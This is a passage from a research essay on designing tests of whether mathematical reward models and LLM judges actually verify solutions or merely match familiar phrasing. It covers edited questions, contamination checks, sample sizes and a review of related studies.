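| Scorer | Number edit, familiar | Number edit, unfamiliar | Numbers kept, familiar | Numbers kept, unfamiliar |
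|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form scorer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Matching scorer | high | high | 0 | 0 |
| Phrase scorer | high | high | high | low |
| Ideal verifier | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A real verifier makes mistakes, so its $D$ will be below 1. A reward model with a $D$ of 0.80 on familiar problems, when the edits keep the numbers, could be either an imperfect verifier or a good phrase scorer. A low $D$ on unfamiliar problems would be ambiguous too, because those problems might just be harder to verify.

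The fall in $D$ between the two groups separates these explanations. An imperfect verifier should make about as many mistakes on new problems as on equally hard old ones, so its $D$ should stay near 0.80, while the phrase scorer's should drop. If a model's $D$ falls from 0.80 to 0.65, 0.15 of its detection depended on familiarity. The remaining 0.65 is far more than the phrase scorer could achieve on new problems, so such a model would be partly verifying and partly matching phrases.

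The size of the fall means little without the level of $D$, since the form scorer has no fall either. If $D$ also drops under the number edits, unfamiliar problems may be disturbing the scores generally. For example, if $D$ falls by 0.15 with the numbers kept and by 0.02 with the numbers changed, the difference of 0.13 is specific to meaning.

An evaluation should also report the two acceptance rates separately, because $D$ can fall in two ways. If it falls from 0.90 − 0.10 to 0.90 − 0.25, the scorer is missing more edits. If it falls to 0.75 − 0.10, the drop is just as large, but the scorer is rejecting more correct solutions. That is also a failure on unfamiliar problems, but it doesn't show that the scorer overlooked the content of the question.

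### Checking that the edits work

An edit sometimes fails to change the answer, which can make a verifier appear to be pattern matching when it isn't. *FaithformBench* (2026) used three language models to check whether deliberate changes to correct solutions had made them wrong. The changes failed to do so clearly more often on harder datasets than on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. Suppose the same is true of edits to questions, and 2 percent of them fail on familiar problems and 17 percent on unfamiliar ones. An ideal verifier's $D$ would then fall by 0.15, from 0.98 on the familiar problems to 0.83 on the unfamiliar ones, without any pattern matching.

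The experimenter therefore has to solve every edited problem. *ReverseMath* (2026) generates problems with known answers and has a language model attempt each one. It discards a problem if the model finds several possible answers, finds the answer in the text, or gets a different answer than expected. The model may be wrong on hard problems, so people should check a sample. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) alters theorems from the abstracts of research papers, and keeps an altered statement only if it contradicts the original but is still plausible. Theorems from new papers could also provide unfamiliar material.

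The edited problem should also be about as hard as the original. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) has two edited versions of each problem, one that the original method still solves and one that needs a harder method. If the harder versions were used only for edits that keep the numbers, a difference in results between kinds of edit could be due to difficulty. Human impressions of difficulty aren't enough to rule this out, because in up to 10 percent of cases a model solved the harder version but neither the original nor the easier one.

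### Neutral edits and a second solution

A scorer might lower its score after any change to the question. Testing for this requires neutral edits that add or replace about as many words but leave the answer the same, such as giving Ana a free carrier bag. If the same language model writes both kinds of edit, comparing them with each other also cancels out the model's stylistic quirks, as in RATE. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) uses a similar control for solutions, adding valid but unusual steps to worked equations, such as multiplying both sides by a constant, to see whether models mistake them for errors.

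Some neutral edits change chatbot reward models' scores very little. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had a language model reword prompts in three ways, differences between the rewordings accounted for 1 to 5 percent of the variation in seven models' scores.

Other edits do change the score for reasons unrelated to the response. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) scored the same responses under two versions of a prompt that differed only in a demographic attribute. Responses written for the version that mentioned a white person scored 0.331 higher under that version than under the one that mentioned a Black person. Responses written for the "Black" prompt also scored higher under the "white" prompt, by 0.153. The average of the two, 0.242, is the preference for the "white" prompt regardless of the response. Half the difference, 0.089, is the bonus for matching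 the prompt the response was written for.

The same calculation works for mathematics if the experimenter adds a solution that is correct for the edited question. In the free pen example, that solution ends in 26 dollars. If the edit lowered every score, it would lower this solution's score too, whereas a verifier should score this solution higher after the edit than before.

### Making unfamiliar problems comparable

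The unfamiliar problems have to be newer than all of the reward model's training data, including the data for the language model it started from. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) suggests a way to check whether a language model has already seen a problem: give it the first 60 percent, then measure how closely its continuation matches the rest and how often it contains the right answer. Most reward models can't write text, so the check has to use the language model they started from. It would miss problems that appeared only in the reward model's own training.

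Matching problems by how often language models solve them is flawed because the models may remember solutions to the old problems. An old problem would then seem easier than it is, and the experimenter would pair it with a new problem that is easier than the old one, which would hide some of the fall from old to new problems. The share of human contestants who solved each problem would be a better guide where competitions publish it.

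Researchers who train their own reward models don't need to match familiar and unfamiliar problems by difficulty. They can split a set of problems in half and train one model on each half. Each half is then familiar to one model and unfamiliar to the other, so averaging the two models' drops in performance from familiar to unfamiliar problems cancels any difference in difficulty between the halves. The earlier study of geometry verifiers used part of this idea by changing only the training data.

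Training on the test's own kind of edit could also raise $D$ without improving understanding. Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues (2026), in *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence*, found this problem in a benchmark where search models have to find a version of a given mathematics problem that a language model has reworded. The researchers trained one search model on pairs that another company's language model wrote using the benchmark's own prompt, and a second on the same number of pairs verified by computer algebra.

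On the benchmark's easiest level, the first model found the right problem 62.4 percent of the time and the second 17.1 percent. On real competition problems printed in two languages, the first model's 45-point lead shrank to 9.7 points, and both models did worse than before training. A reward model trained on edited questions therefore needs a test with edits from a different source, preferably including some that people wrote.

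### How many problems the test needs

If $D$ is 0.80 on familiar problems and 0.65 on unfamiliar ones, the experiment has to tell a detection rate of 80 percent from one of 65 percent. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of problems per group:

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

Here $p_1 = 0.80$, $p_2 = 0.65$, and $\bar p = 0.725$ is their average. The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent significance level, and 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The result is about 138 problems per group. Detecting a fall from 0.80 to 0.75 would take about 1,094 per group.

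The estimate treats $D$ as a simple proportion, which is right if the scorer never rejects a solution with the original question and then accepts it with the edited one. If the scorer does this for 5 percent of solutions, $D$ is noisier and each group needs a little over 200 problems. Subtracting the fall for number edits also adds noise. If $D$ for number edits is 0.90 in both groups and each kind of edit uses separate problems, the requirement is again about 200 problems.

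These have to be different problems. Ten solutions to one problem share the same edit and often the same method, so they provide much less information than solutions to ten problems. The supply of new problems may therefore be the main constraint. The 2026 AIME had 30, and *Hard2Verify* drew on ten competitions to collect 80.

### Studies that have run part of the test

A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that ran the whole design on reward models. Xu and colleagues and *Reward Under Attack* changed the numbers in mathematics questions, but neither compared these changes with matching edits that kept the numbers, or familiar problems with unfamiliar ones. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used reworded and related prompts, which comes close to comparing neutral and meaning-changing edits. But a response to a related request may still be partly helpful, so it is unclear when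 a good scorer should reject it.

The closest crossed design is in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026), which tests general language models as judges and edits the solutions instead of the questions. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo took 720 solutions with correct answers and made four altered copies of each. Each of the three judges evaluated every version three times, and its majority verdict counted. The table shows the percentage of solutions each judge accepted.

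| Change to the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 98 | 90 |
| One number in the middle of the reasoning | 93 | 98 | 92 |
| Final answer only | 18 | 34 | 71 |
| Final answer wherever it appears | 25 | 54 | 62 |

In the remaining copies, deleting the last quarter of the reasoning but keeping the answer lowered acceptance by only 3 to 8 points.

The two larger judges, V4-Flash and Qwen3.6, accepted a wrong answer more often when it appeared throughout the solution. Taşaltı and colleagues conclude that agreement between the reasoning and the answer dominates these judges' verdicts, but a judge that only looked for agreement would have accepted nearly all of the consistent wrong solutions. Agreement raised V4-Flash's acceptance rate for wrong answers by only 7 points, leaving it 68 points below the rate for unaltered solutions. For Qwen3.6, the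 figures are 20 and 44 points.

That doesn't prove the judges solved the problems, because replacing 42 with 43 everywhere turns "20 + 22 = 42" into a visible arithmetic mistake, which a judge could catch without seeing the question. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) build cleaner consistent errors by inserting one invalid step into a formal chain of reasoning and recomputing everything after it.

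The judges' failure to detect a number changed in the middle of a long solution is also hard to interpret, because the researchers didn't check by hand whether later steps used that number. Some of the changes may have been in side remarks, where a reasonable grader would treat them as slips.

The study included problems from 2026 and Portuguese school exams from 2006 to 2023. Wrong final answers lowered the two larger judges' acceptance by 47 to 98 points, depending on the benchmark, with the largest drop on the Portuguese exams. The judges' familiarity with older problems could explain that larger drop, but these exams are also much easier and have shorter solutions, so the comparison can't show which factor caused it.

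The 720 solutions are also weaker evidence than they appear. Three of the five benchmarks were the same 30 AIME problems in English, Portuguese and Turkish, and 432 of the solutions came from those three.

Researchers could fairly easily fill the two cells for familiar problems when testing mathematical reward models. *Reward Under Attack* already provides ProcessBench questions with changed numbers, so they would only need to add neutral edits and edits that keep the numbers.
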